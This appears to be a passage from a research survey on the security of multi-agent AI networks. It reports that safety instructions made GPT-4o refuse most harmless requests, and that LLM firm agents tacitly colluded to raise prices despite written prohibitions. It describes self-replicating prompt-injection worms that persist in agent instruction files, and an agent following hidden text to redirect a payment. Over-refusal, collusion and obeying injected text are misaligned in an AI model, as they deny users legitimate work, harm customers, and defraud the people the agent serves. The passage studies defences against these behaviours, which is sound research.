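The "security tax" of the title is the cooperation that a network loses when its agents become more suspicious. In these tests, only the safety instructions caused a large loss. One version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion when it had safety instructions, but the active ones cut its acceptance of harmless requests from 91.7% to 16.7%. The vaccines barely reduced acceptance, though accepting odd requests is only a rough guide to how well agents work together.

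Here the protection did not spread from agent to agent, because the researchers vaccinated all seven. Interaction may have added something, since the active vaccine, which encouraged agents to warn each other, did better than the passive one. But the difference was 6.7 percentage points, not much more than chance could produce with 180 runs of each. The difference might also come from the active vaccine making each agent firmer, and the active instructions did hardly any better than the passive ones. The passive vaccine did not help GPT-4o mini, which stayed at 50%, the same as without a defence.

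These vaccines were meant to be general, so they described a different attack from the one in the test. Shen and colleagues have more specific vaccines in mind, each containing rules or model adjustments aimed at one pattern of attack. They warn that a vaccine protecting an agent's reasoning would not stop an attack on its tools. If so, agents would need many vaccines, and an attacker could look for attacks that none of them covered.

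### Worms that survive a restart

Agent worms became a research subject in 2024, when Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated one, Morris II, on AI email assistants. The worm that Microsoft Research tested two years later existed only in messages. Agents that keep files between sessions face a worse problem, because a worm saved in a file can return each time the agent starts.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied this danger on OpenClaw, the software that most Moltbook agents use. OpenClaw agents load their standing instructions from text files that they can also edit. In an isolated test network, a worm got into the victim's instructions, ran there and tried to spread in 63% of 2,250 trials. The rate varied from 40% to 84% across five models.

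In a separate set of 90 trials with five restarts each, no agent ever removed the worm from its own instructions. This means γ in the equation was zero, so without outside intervention the infection would eventually reach every agent it could. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the possible effect of outside cleaning if each agent met five others per cycle. If 5% of infected agents were cleaned each cycle, 95–97% of agents would end up infected, and even if half were cleaned, 37–58% would. The calculation treats all agents as equally connected. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real outbreaks would probably be slower, partly because people might notice the strange requests.

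The easiest defence is to write a warning into the agent's instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested three levels of warning, taken from files that OpenClaw users had published. General caution lowered the worm's success rate from 65% to 55% on the four models in this test. Adding a statement that outside content is data, not instructions, lowered it to 53%. The strongest version added a rule that the agent must never change its own files because of a message, a web page or an add-on, and the worm still succeeded 37% of the time.

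Most of these failures had the same cause. Once the worm's text was in the instruction file, the agent gave it the same authority as the warning. The agent tended to follow the worm, which gave concrete numbered steps. In the laboratory experiment, the attack arrived as a message and never became part of the agent's own instructions, so it did not have the same authority as the safety instructions.

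Controls outside the model's reasoning had much clearer effects. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the commands that agents could run, the worm's harmful commands stopped completely. But the worm still entered the instructions in 75% of trials (79% without the restriction) and attempted to spread in 70% (76% without). A *sandbox*, which confines an agent's tools to a temporary environment and discards any changes afterwards, cut harmful commands, entry and attempts to spread to zero because the worm could no longer reach the permanent file. It could still fail if an attacker found a way out.

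The sandbox also has to be switched on. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files published on GitHub, and none of them enabled it. Published files may not be typical of all users, but many of the people who published these had taken some precautions, since 51 of the files required callers to authenticate themselves. Authentication does not stop a worm that arrives in an ordinary conversation.

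### Breaking the chain outside the model

A sandbox that discards all changes also discards useful ones, such as notes for the next day. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, try to keep those. They start from the premise that a lasting worm needs three steps in order: text from an attacker gets into a file, the model later reads that file, and the agent then does something risky, such as running a command or messaging another agent.

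Ordinary permissions cannot single out this sequence, because each step may be allowed for good reasons. When Zha and Wang turned off messaging, the worm stayed in the agent's files but could not spread. When they turned off file writing, it spread but did not last. Turning off both stopped the worm but also kept the agent from doing its normal work.

Their defence, RTW-A, labels any text that comes from outside, or that an agent writes after reading such text, as tainted. The software that runs the agent then enforces four rules:

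- The agent cannot change its core instruction files while it is running.
- The model cannot read a tainted file while it has the power to take risky actions, though a simple program may still check the file.
- New memories become trusted only if they fit a fixed format, which has no room for commands or new permissions.
- After reading outside text, the agent loses its risky powers until someone resets its context, approves the action, or an independent check clears the text.

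Zha and Wang prove that under these rules no attacker's text can complete the three-step chain, however many agents or files it passes through. The proof assumes that the software intercepts every relevant read and every risky action, that labels survive restarts, that the system can recognise a clean starting state, and that the model can never clear a label itself. It does not depend on the model recognising an attack, so more persuasive wording does not help the attacker. This is good evidence for the external claim, at least for lasting worms. In tests on one of three agent frameworks, RTW-A blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated, but they have not yet published how much it slows agents down.

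Zha and Wang report that legitimate work continued normally in their tests. The fourth rule, which counts sending a message to another agent as a risky action, may be harder to apply to trade between companies. In the lamp shipment, the buyer's agent reads a quote from the manufacturer and then has to write to the haulier. Because the quote is outside text, the agent could not send that message until a person approved it or an independent check cleared the quote. It would need the same approval or check after almost every reply it received.

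## Majority agreement and fake identities

Other agents could supply an independent check. Suppose several retailers buy from the lamp manufacturer. Before paying into a changed account, the buyer's agent could ask the other retailers' agents which account they use and go with the majority. A single liar could not then redirect the money. But the method depends on who votes and on whether the honest voters can all be wrong at the same time.

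### How many liars a group can withstand

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), imagined generals camped around a city who must agree to attack or retreat. They can communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors. Computer scientists still call a component *Byzantine* if it may do anything, including sending different messages to different recipients.

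The main difficulty is that a traitor can tell one general "attack" and another "retreat", so that two loyal generals count different votes and reach different decisions. If every general announced his opinion to all the others at once, they could simply count the votes. Lamport and colleagues therefore studied a smaller task, in which one commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. A group that can do this can repeat it for each general's opinion, so that every loyal general counts the same votes.

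Three generals cannot guarantee agreement if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant reports being told to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave conflicting orders. He has to attack because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who was told to retreat has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants act differently by giving them different orders.

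Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what he heard from the commander, then follows the majority of the three reports, including his own. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they make the same decision.

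In general, withstanding *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 participants. If a smaller group could do it, three generals could solve the three-general problem by each simulating up to a third of that group, but that problem has no solution. With 13 participants, four of them traitors, the original method can take 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8 = 95,040 messages for a single order, although participants can combine many of them.

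With unforgeable signatures, three generals are enough. The second lieutenant can no longer invent a "retreat" order, because he cannot sign it as the commander. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants show them to each other, see that he is a traitor, and fall back on a choice they agreed on beforehand. The method works for any number of traitors.

But a signature that shows who sent a message doesn't show that the message is true. Lamport and colleagues note that when a sensor is faulty, the method can guarantee only that everyone uses the same reading. A vote on the manufacturer's account number would still need more honest voters than liars, since eleven liars with valid signatures would outvote ten honest agents.

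### Whether language models reach agreement

The theorem shows that a method exists when there are enough honest participants, but not that a group of language models will find one by talking. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of four, eight or 16 agents try to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with its own number and had no reason to prefer it. A group succeeded if, within 50 rounds, all its agents settled on a number that one of them had started with.

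With no liars present, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, and the largest groups did worse than the smallest. The better of the two models succeeded in 75.4% of runs when its instructions did not mention liars, but only 59.1% when they warned that there might be some. When the researchers added real liars, the liars mostly stopped the group from agreeing and rarely led it to a bad number, so of the three security goals, they damaged availability more than integrity.

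A simple fixed rule can help a lot. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave a similar task to 15 honest agents and a varying number of liars, some pushing the group towards high numbers and others towards low ones. In theory, 15 honest agents can withstand seven liars, the most a group of 22 can tolerate, but they often failed with two. The researchers then had software delete the six highest and six lowest proposals before each honest agent saw the rest. In ten runs each with zero, two and four liars, the agents agreed 60%, 30% and 20% of the time without this filter, and every time with it.

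The liars did not know about the filter and pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a liar who stayed within the honest agents' range could get past it. Both experiments used small models, and neither had a correct number. With account numbers, one is correct, and the highest is no more suspicious than any other.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on questions with correct answers. Four ran on GPT-5, two ran on the weaker GPT-4o, and the seventh was hostile and always claimed to be fully confident. Under an earlier method, which gives more weight to answers whose senders report high confidence, the agents' average accuracy on 30 commonsense questions fell from 69.0% to 14.3% as they talked. In the new method, each agent scores the others' answers itself, discards up to three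 that score worse than its own, and then reconsiders. Average accuracy was 69.5% both before and after the discussion.

The new method prevented the damage, but on these questions the agents would have done as well without talking. On mathematics problems, the weaker agents improved from 26% to 34% while the stronger ones fell from 81% to 78%. The method also relies on each agent's ability to judge an answer by reasoning, but the buyer's agent cannot work out by reasoning which account belongs to the manufacturer.

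In the Byzantine generals problem, a traitor can lie to a loyal general but cannot turn him into a traitor by talking to him. When agents converse freely, a worm can convert them this way, so the number of liars can grow during the vote. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that the classical theory did not consider threats from agents that communicate in ordinary language. Anand and Pappas's filter avoids this problem because it passes on only numbers.

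### When honest agents make the same mistake

Suppose that five honest agents each get a question wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are *independent*, meaning that one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, the majority is wrong only when at least three err at once. The chance that exactly three err is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%, and the chance that four or five err is about 0.05%, so the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. If all five always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single agent. Copies of one model that read the same document may come close to always erring together.

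Agents that run on different models are not independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Each model was wrong on 28–36% of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, apart from some items being harder than others, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

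Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes. For *k* voters whose errors have an average correlation φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 give about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Many of the sentences were ambiguous enough to divide people too, which may make the models look worse than they are. But the number of effective votes stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 on other tasks.

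Mistaken models distort a majority vote more when they choose the same wrong answer than when they split among different ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

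Choosing models from different developers is the obvious remedy, but it may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two checkers both accept the same false claim. If they separately accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

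Two independent checkers that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 1% of them. Gorbett and colleagues, using a simple readout of the models' internal activity, measured an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Those correlations would raise the 1% to 4.2% and 3.3%. The actual rates of shared error were 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs. With a second kind of readout, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Each checker's accuracy mattered at least as much as its model family.

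*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with other equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The reduction was only 0.2 per 100 questions on one benchmark but 4.3 on the hardest, where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. For a payment, fewer wrong answers are worth the extra unanswered questions, because an agent that gets no clear answer can telephone the manufacturer. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so the votes of better models may be less independent.

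A vote cannot produce the correct answer to a question that every model gets wrong, and there can be such questions even when the average correlation between pairs of models' errors is low. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All the models missed the same 5.2% of the problems, over twice the share expected from the correlations between pairs. That is only 17 problems, and some may reflect faulty answer keys or grading.

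As with the self-checking pair, an attacker can cause shared errors deliberately. Thirteen agents can withstand four liars, but if five of them run on one model, a single text that hijacks that model puts the group over its limit. The security of such a vote therefore depends on how many agents one attack could compromise, which may depend more on the number of different models than on the number of agents.

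### One party under many names

So far, each voter has been a separate party. Suppose instead that ten honest agents vote on an open platform and one attacker registers four fake agents. Withstanding four liars takes 13 participants, and there are 14, so the honest agents can still reach agreement. A fifth fake raises the total to 15, but withstanding five liars takes 16. With signatures, the honest agents could outvote up to nine fakes. If registration is free, neither limit protects them, because the attacker can keep registering agents until it wins the vote.

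Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named the **Sybil attack**, in which one party poses as many independent ones. The fake auditors who vouched for one another on Microsoft's platform were a small example. Signatures do not prevent it, since the attacker can create a new key for every name. If names were free, a cheat could also abandon a bad reputation and start again.

Douceur asked how a participant could tell whether two names belong to different parties. It could rely on a trusted authority, test the names itself, or accept names that others vouch for. He showed that without a trusted authority, testing and vouching can do little to establish that the names belong to different parties.

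A direct test has to demand something that one party could not do twice at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a minute. Douceur's example uses a *hash function*, which scrambles any input into an unpredictable string of bits. The challenger sends a random number, and the other party must find a value to combine with it so that the hash of the two ends in, say, 30 zeros. The only known way to find one is to try one possibility after another, and each extra zero doubles the average work, but checking an answer takes a single calculation.

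A puzzle used to test whether participants are separate parties must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to solve. An attacker with 1,000 times as much computing power can therefore solve 1,000 puzzles in the time allowed and pass as 1,000 parties. All participants must also be tested at the same time, or the attacker can use the same computer to solve one puzzle after another under different names.

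Vouching makes the problem worse in some ways. If a newcomer needs five participants to vouch for it, an attacker who already has five accepted names can vouch for any number of new ones. Even an attacker with a single weak computer can get 20 names accepted if 100 honest participants do not coordinate their tests, by presenting a different name to each group of five.

Without an authority, a network can limit fake names only if everyone has nearly the same resources, everyone tests all the names at the same time, and each name must be vouched for by more participants than there are liars. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. They look even less realistic for AI agents, since anyone with a credit card can rent a thousand times the computing power of a laptop.

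This result is close to the kind of proof that would count heavily against the strong claim, because the attack succeeds unless someone supplies a particular condition. However, it applies only to protection that depends on counting participants. If the carrier's agent warns the buyer's agent and attaches last month's signed invoice, the invoice is equally good evidence whether the carrier has one identity or fifty.

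Some networks rely on an authority without their designers realising it. Douceur's example is a storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, which central bodies allocate. If those bodies had changed how they allocated addresses, they could have weakened the system without any change to its code. An authority that ties each agent to a registered company would make fake voters expensive, but real voters could still be dishonest. Reid and colleagues point out that an attacker can also gain extra voices by taking over other people's agents. They cite an experiment in which a few controlled agents argued so confidently that they moved the other agents in a debate towards the attacker's answer.

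### Paying for each vote

Bitcoin is the best example of security arising from interaction among strangers. Somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto described this digital currency in 2008. Its participants come and go freely and keep a shared record of payments without anybody checking who they are. The main danger is that a buyer receives what they paid for and then gets the network to adopt a record that omits the payment.

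Bitcoin prevents this with **proof of work**, which gives participants influence in proportion to the computing they do. *Miners* gather recent payments into a block and race to solve a puzzle much like Douceur's. The winner adds its block to the chain of earlier blocks and collects a reward, and the others check the block and build on it. If there are two versions of the chain, everyone follows the one that took more work. To erase a payment reliably, an attacker has to build a rival chain faster than the honest miners combined, which takes more than half of the computing power. Creating fake identities does not help the attacker because it adds no computing power.

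No single Bitcoin miner guarantees the record, so the protection does emerge from interaction, but it depends on two outside conditions. Computing power has to be expensive, or an attacker could use it to outvote everyone else, just as they could with fake identities. The miners also have to follow a fixed protocol. Bitcoin's software counts work the same way whatever messages it receives, but a clever message may well persuade a language model to count it differently. Even this best case therefore supports only the conditional claim that security can emerge from interaction if certain conditions are supplied from outside.

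Costly votes are also expensive for the honest. Budish (2025), in *Trust at Scale*, makes the argument with three short equations. Let *N* be the honest miners' computing power, *c* the cost of running one unit of it for the time one block takes, and *R* the reward per block. Miners keep joining until their costs use up the reward, so

Nc = R

An attacker has to match the honest miners for as long as the attack lasts. If that is *t* blocks, the attack costs about *tNc*. It is unprofitable only if this exceeds *V*, the amount the attacker stands to gain:

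tNc > V

Replacing *Nc* with *R* gives

tR > V

The network must therefore pay its miners more, over the length of an attack, than a thief could gain from one. It must always do so, because an attack could come at any moment.

According to Budish, miners have earned about $250,000 per block in recent years, or $36 million a day. If an attack took ten blocks, then under the equation Bitcoin would be safe only against thefts of up to $2.5 million. Deterring a $1 billion theft would take $100 million per block, or $14.4 billion a day. Bitcoin could be less secure than these figures suggest, because an attacker also collects rewards for the blocks it adds, which under ideal conditions would cover the whole cost of the attack.

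Budish compares this with a bank that has guards but no police or courts behind it. The bank would always need enough guards to defeat any gang that might find robbing it worthwhile. An ordinary bank needs far fewer, because one police force protects many banks and the threat of prison deters robbers who never meet a guard.

The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose 100 honest agents each spend 10p of computing power to vote on the manufacturer's account number. An attacker could outvote them for a little over £10 and redirect the £18,000 payment for the lamps. To make the fraud unprofitable, the honest agents would together have to spend about £18,000 on that one vote.

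One reply is that an attack would cost far more than the computing it uses. Bitcoin miners own specialised chips that have few other uses, so an attack that destroyed confidence in the currency would make the attacker's own chips nearly worthless. Budish accepts this and estimates that it could raise the cost of an attack by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which may explain why nobody has attacked Bitcoin in this way. But this protection depends on the system being vulnerable to collapse, and it would not deter somebody who wanted that collapse, such as a speculator who had bet against the currency.

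A better design might punish only the attacker. In *proof of stake*, participants deposit coins and vote in proportion to their deposits, and the protocol can destroy the deposit of anyone who signs two conflicting records, much as the lieutenants could expose a commander who signed two orders. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) proves that targeted punishment is impossible for a broad class of protocols that includes Bitcoin's. It is possible for a class that includes the proof-of-stake version of Ethereum, another large cryptocurrency, but only under certain conditions.

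Another defense is to reduce what an attacker can gain. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) cites a variant of Bitcoin's protocol that needs an honest majority to keep adding payments, but not to keep the record consistent. An attacker with most of the computing power could then halt the system but not rewrite the record. That would remove the profit from erasing payments, though not from blackmail or sabotage. The paper also considers miners who do useful calculations instead of solving puzzles, and finds that the cost of an attack would still rise only in proportion to the reward.

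The companies in the lamp shipment would gain little from any of this, because they know each other's legal names and can go to court. Costly votes make more sense for agents that meet on the open web with no shared authority, and mainly when the sums at stake are small.

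## Reputation, incentives and sanctions

Courts protect the companies in the lamp shipment by punishing cheats afterwards. Trading partners can also punish cheats without a court, by refusing to deal with them again. If future business is worth enough, honesty earns more than cheating, and agents would protect one another by pursuing their principals' interests.

### When honesty pays for itself

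Economists study this with the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both do better if both are honest than if both cheat. Suppose the retailer's agent and the manufacturer's agent trade once a month. If both are honest, each side earns £1,000. A side that cheats an honest partner, by sending inferior lamps or not paying for good ones, earns £3,000, and the partner loses £2,000. If both cheat, neither earns anything. If they traded only once, each side would do better by cheating.

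Now let δ be the probability that another trade follows each one. Each agent deals honestly until the other cheats and never deals honestly with it again. An agent that stays honest can expect to earn 1,000 × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals 1,000/(1 − δ). A cheat earns £3,000 once and nothing afterwards. Honesty therefore pays if

1,000/(1 − δ) ≥ 3,000

which means that δ must be at least 2/3. If δ is 0.9, honesty is worth £10,000 and easily beats cheating. If δ is 0.5, it is worth only £2,000. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, surveys the theory behind such calculations. If an honest trade earns 1 and cheating adds *g* to that, the general condition is δ ≥ g/(1 + g). Economists call δ a measure of patience, since it can also allow for money next month being worth less than money today.

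This calculation involves no enforcer. It shows that honesty can last but doesn't guarantee it, because two agents that always expect each other to cheat also have no reason to change. The threat also weakens as the temptation grows. To deter a theft of £18,000, δ would have to be at least 17/18, or about 0.94, and an attacker who plans to steal once and disappear has a δ of zero.

The threat of losing future business also can't deter an agent that isn't choosing to cheat. The supplier's agent put a stranger's account number on the invoice because it was following hidden text, not because it had weighed the immediate gain against future trade. In such cases, the threat can at most give the manufacturer a reason to protect its agent better.

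### Punishment by strangers

The buyer's agent may use a particular haulier only once, in which case it cannot threaten to withdraw later business. Kandori (1992) proved in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that other members of a community can punish a cheat instead. In one of his results, members need to know only what has happened to them. Each agent deals honestly until somebody cheats it, and then cheats everyone it meets.

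The cheating then spreads like the infections in Cowpox. If agents pair up at random, the number of cheats at first doubles each round, and about half of a group of 1,000 will be cheating after nine or ten rounds. In a group of a million, this takes about 19 rounds. The first cheat eventually meets mostly other cheats and loses the benefits of honest trade, so a patient agent would not start cheating.

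Punishing the whole community for one offence is harsh, and a single mistake can set it off. Wolitzky describes a more basic problem. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has an independent 1% chance of being a type that always cheats. There will be about 100 such agents, and the number could easily be ten higher or lower. If one more agent cheats, the rest of the group will behave almost as they would have anyway, so that agent keeps the gain and hardly adds to its own later punishment. Every self-interested agent can reason this way, and in a large enough anonymous group nearly all of them end up cheating, however patient they are. A network of AI agents will probably always contain some that cheat regardless, because attackers can build them or take them over.

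Recognising partners helps if the same pairs meet often, since each agent can then deter its partner by threatening to retaliate. When pairs rarely meet, each encounter reveals the conduct of only one agent out of thousands, and by the time the community has learned enough to punish an offender, the punishment is too far in the future to deter it.

Large communities therefore need better information. In Kandori's other main result, every agent carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes systematically with its conduct. A community with such labels can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members. If everyone could see every action, members of a large group would not have to be more patient than members of a small one. Wolitzky adds that gossip can be enough in theory, if partners tell each other what they think of everyone else before they trade.

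Both remedies depend on honest reports, which agents may not give, as the smear on Microsoft's platform showed. People can be unreliable reporters too. On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other. Wolitzky cites evidence from 2006 and 2007 that sellers often waited for the buyer's rating and gave a bad rating in return for a bad one, which gave cheated buyers a reason to keep quiet. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from retaliating this way. Sellers' reputations depended on buyers' ratings, but the operator had to change the rules before it could rely on those ratings.

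Some communities manage without a central record. Wolitzky describes a study by Karlan and colleagues of lending in two shantytowns in Lima, which treats friendships as collateral. A friend of both parties can vouch for a borrower, and loses the friendship if the borrower doesn't repay. When several people vouch in a chain, the least valuable relationship in the chain limits the loan. Agents could extend credit to strangers in the same way. If the manufacturer vouched for an unknown haulier, the buyer's agent might trust the haulier up to the value the manufacturer placed on the retailer's business. Creating fake identities would not raise this limit, because they would have no valuable relationships to lose. But the limit makes the method unsuitable for large sums between companies with few ties.

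### Offenders with new names

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how much cooperation survives when offenders can shed a bad reputation by taking a new name for free. In their model, players meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, and everyone can look up what each name has done. After each round, some players leave and new ones replace them.

If names are permanent, a mild rule works: deal honestly with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. But if players can easily replace their names, a cheater can register again and be trusted as a newcomer. The community could respond by stopping all cooperation after any offence, but then a single slip or malicious player would end honest dealing for everyone.

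Making newcomers put up with worse treatment until they have a good record does deter cheating. Established players sometimes cheat newcomers during this period, and a player who cheats and starts again as a newcomer would have to go through it a second time. Friedman and Resnick found milder versions on real sites. For example, some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear but sent goods to established buyers immediately.

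The dues fall on honest newcomers as well as on returning cheats. If a share α of the players leaves each round, and full cooperation is worth 1 to each player per round, then the average under the dues system is

1 − α/(2 − α)

With 10% leaving, this is about 0.95, so the community loses about 5% of what it could have had. Friedman and Resnick prove that when new names are free, no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes.

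A 5% loss seems small for doing without any authority over names, but the proof assumes that less than 30% of players leave each round, and a company may create an agent for a single errand and delete it afterwards. For the threat to work, the reputation would have to belong to the company. The dues also have to be at least as large as the gain from cheating. A haulier that could disappear with £18,000 worth of lamps would have to accept poor terms that cost it about that much before anybody trusted it with such a load, so honest small hauliers might never start.

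An entry fee has similar faults. Friedman and Resnick show that if some players are much richer than others, a fee that keeps out poor honest players may still be too low to deter rich cheats. They prefer *once-in-a-lifetime identifiers*. A trusted intermediary checks each applicant's identity and certifies one name per person for each marketplace. A cryptographic method lets it certify the name without seeing it, much as someone can sign a paper inside a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Traders can keep their real identities private but cannot escape a bad record. This restores full cooperation in the model, apart from mistakes, but like defences against Sybil attacks, it needs an authority that can tell whether two applicants are the same party.

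### When one company's carelessness harms another

Reputation works best when a victim can tell who caused the harm. It is less effective against carelessness, because an attack that enters through one company's agent may harm another company, which may never find out where the attack came from. Kunreuther and Heal (2003) studied this kind of spillover in *Interdependent Security*, beginning with airlines. An airline that screens all its own passengers' bags can still load an unscreened bag from a connecting flight.

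Suppose the retailer and the manufacturer would each lose 100 if an attack succeeded. An unprotected company has a 20% chance of a direct breach. It also has a 50% chance of passing an infection to its partner, even if it suffers no harm itself. Protection costs 15 and stops all direct breaches, but it doesn't stop infections from the partner. Each company can lose the 100 only once. The table gives each company's expected cost, with the retailer's first.

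| | Manufacturer protects | Manufacturer does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| **Retailer protects** | 15, 15 | 65, 20 |
| **Retailer does not protect** | 20, 65 | 60, 60 |

If only the retailer protects itself, it pays 15 and still has a 50% chance of losing 100, so its expected cost is 65. If neither does, each has a 20% chance of a direct breach and, in the other 80% of cases, a 50% chance of infection. The total chance of a breach or infection is 20% + 40%, or 60%.

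When both companies protect themselves, either one would raise its own cost from 15 to 20 by stopping. When neither does, either one would raise its own cost from 60 to 65 by starting. Both situations are therefore stable, so two sensible companies can stay unprotected indefinitely, even though this costs each of them four times as much.

Protection saves an agent 20 if its partner is protected, but only 10 if the partner isn't, because half of the time an infection from the partner would have caused the loss anyway. At a price of 15, protection is therefore worth buying only if the partner is protected. The saving falls to 5 with two unprotected partners and to 2.5 with three. Kunreuther and Heal write that in some situations the incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected agents grows. This is a serious problem for the strong claim because it can arise even when no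 attacker studies the defence and every participant is honest.

But once all the companies have protection, they need no continuing enforcement to keep it. Heal and Kunreuther, in *Interdependent Security: A General Model*, work out when a few participants can lead a whole group to adopt protection. Suppose three companies face the same risks, but protection costs only 8. If none has it, each would save only 5 by buying it, so none does. If an insurer pays for one company's protection, each of the others has only one unprotected partner left and would save 10 by buying it, so both do. The first company now has two protected partners and would pay for its own protection if the insurer stopped.

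Repeated dealing could have the same effect if the retailer refused to trade with unprotected suppliers. But the retailer would need to know which suppliers are protected, and an unprotected supplier can claim to be. Kunreuther and Heal consider third-party inspections for this reason, along with insurance, liability, fines, subsidies and regulation. Most of these come from outside the interaction, though some might only be needed to start it.

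### Two firms under three kinds of rule

Repeated dealing can also sustain cooperation that harms outsiders. Two competitors may keep prices high because each knows the other would retaliate if it expanded. The customers who pay those prices are not part of the arrangement and cannot punish it.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether rules or sanctions could prevent this among AI agents in a *Cournot market*, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. They copied the market from an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which agents had divided a market between them without exchanging messages. Each of two firms could make up to 100 units per round, in any mix of two products. One firm could make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. Each product's price in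 dollars was 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* was the number of units the two firms made of it together.

With these figures, two firms that each respond as profitably as possible to the other's output would each make about 47 units of the product that costs them less to make and 27 of the other. Both products would sell for about $63, and each firm would earn about $1,444 per round. If each firm instead made 60 units of its lower-cost product and left the other to its rival, prices would rise to $70 and each firm's profit to $1,800. Neither firm would need to propose this, because each can see what the other produced in earlier rounds.

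A language model ran each firm, with instructions to maximise the firm's long-run profit. It saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept notes for itself. Three of the six line-ups paired a model with a copy of itself (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and three paired different models. The researchers ran each line-up 15 times under each of three regimes, for 90 runs per regime.

In the *ungoverned* regime, the agents received no rules about competition. In the *constitutional* regime, a written notice prohibited them from coordinating output, dividing the market or restricting production to raise prices. It warned that their decisions might be monitored, but agents that ignored the notice faced no penalty.

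The *institutional* regime added enforcement under a published **governance graph**, a file that lists every status a firm can have and every permitted move between them. A firm could move from good standing to a warning, then to fines, then to suspension, and it could also move back. One program checked the public figures for suspicious patterns, such as a firm concentrating on one product or both firms changing their output together. A second program applied the penalties, could make only the moves in the graph, and recorded each one in a permanent log. Neither program used a language model. The fines rose from 35% to 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Suspension shut a firm out of the market for several rounds. Before each round, both agents received a notice of their own status, their rival's status and how a firm could recover.

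The design rests on a simple condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here *p* is the probability that the monitor catches the firm and a penalty follows, *S* is the expected size of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example above, Δπ is $356 per round. If the monitor caught half of all collusion, the penalty would have to average at least $711. A 35% fine on $1,800 is $630, slightly too little, but a 75% fine is $1,350, which should be enough.

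Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how far a single firm dominated each product and how far each firm specialised, both relative to the competitive benchmark. They combined the two measures into a scale from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe).

| | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level of collusion (0–4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs at level 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
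| Runs at level 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Dominance of one firm, above benchmark | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Highest specialisation, above benchmark | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written prohibition made little difference overall. It lowered the average collusion level from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok-4 Fast agents but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini agents. Sanctions lowered it in all six combinations of models, to between 1.53 and 2.07. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so using models from several suppliers would not have solved the problem.

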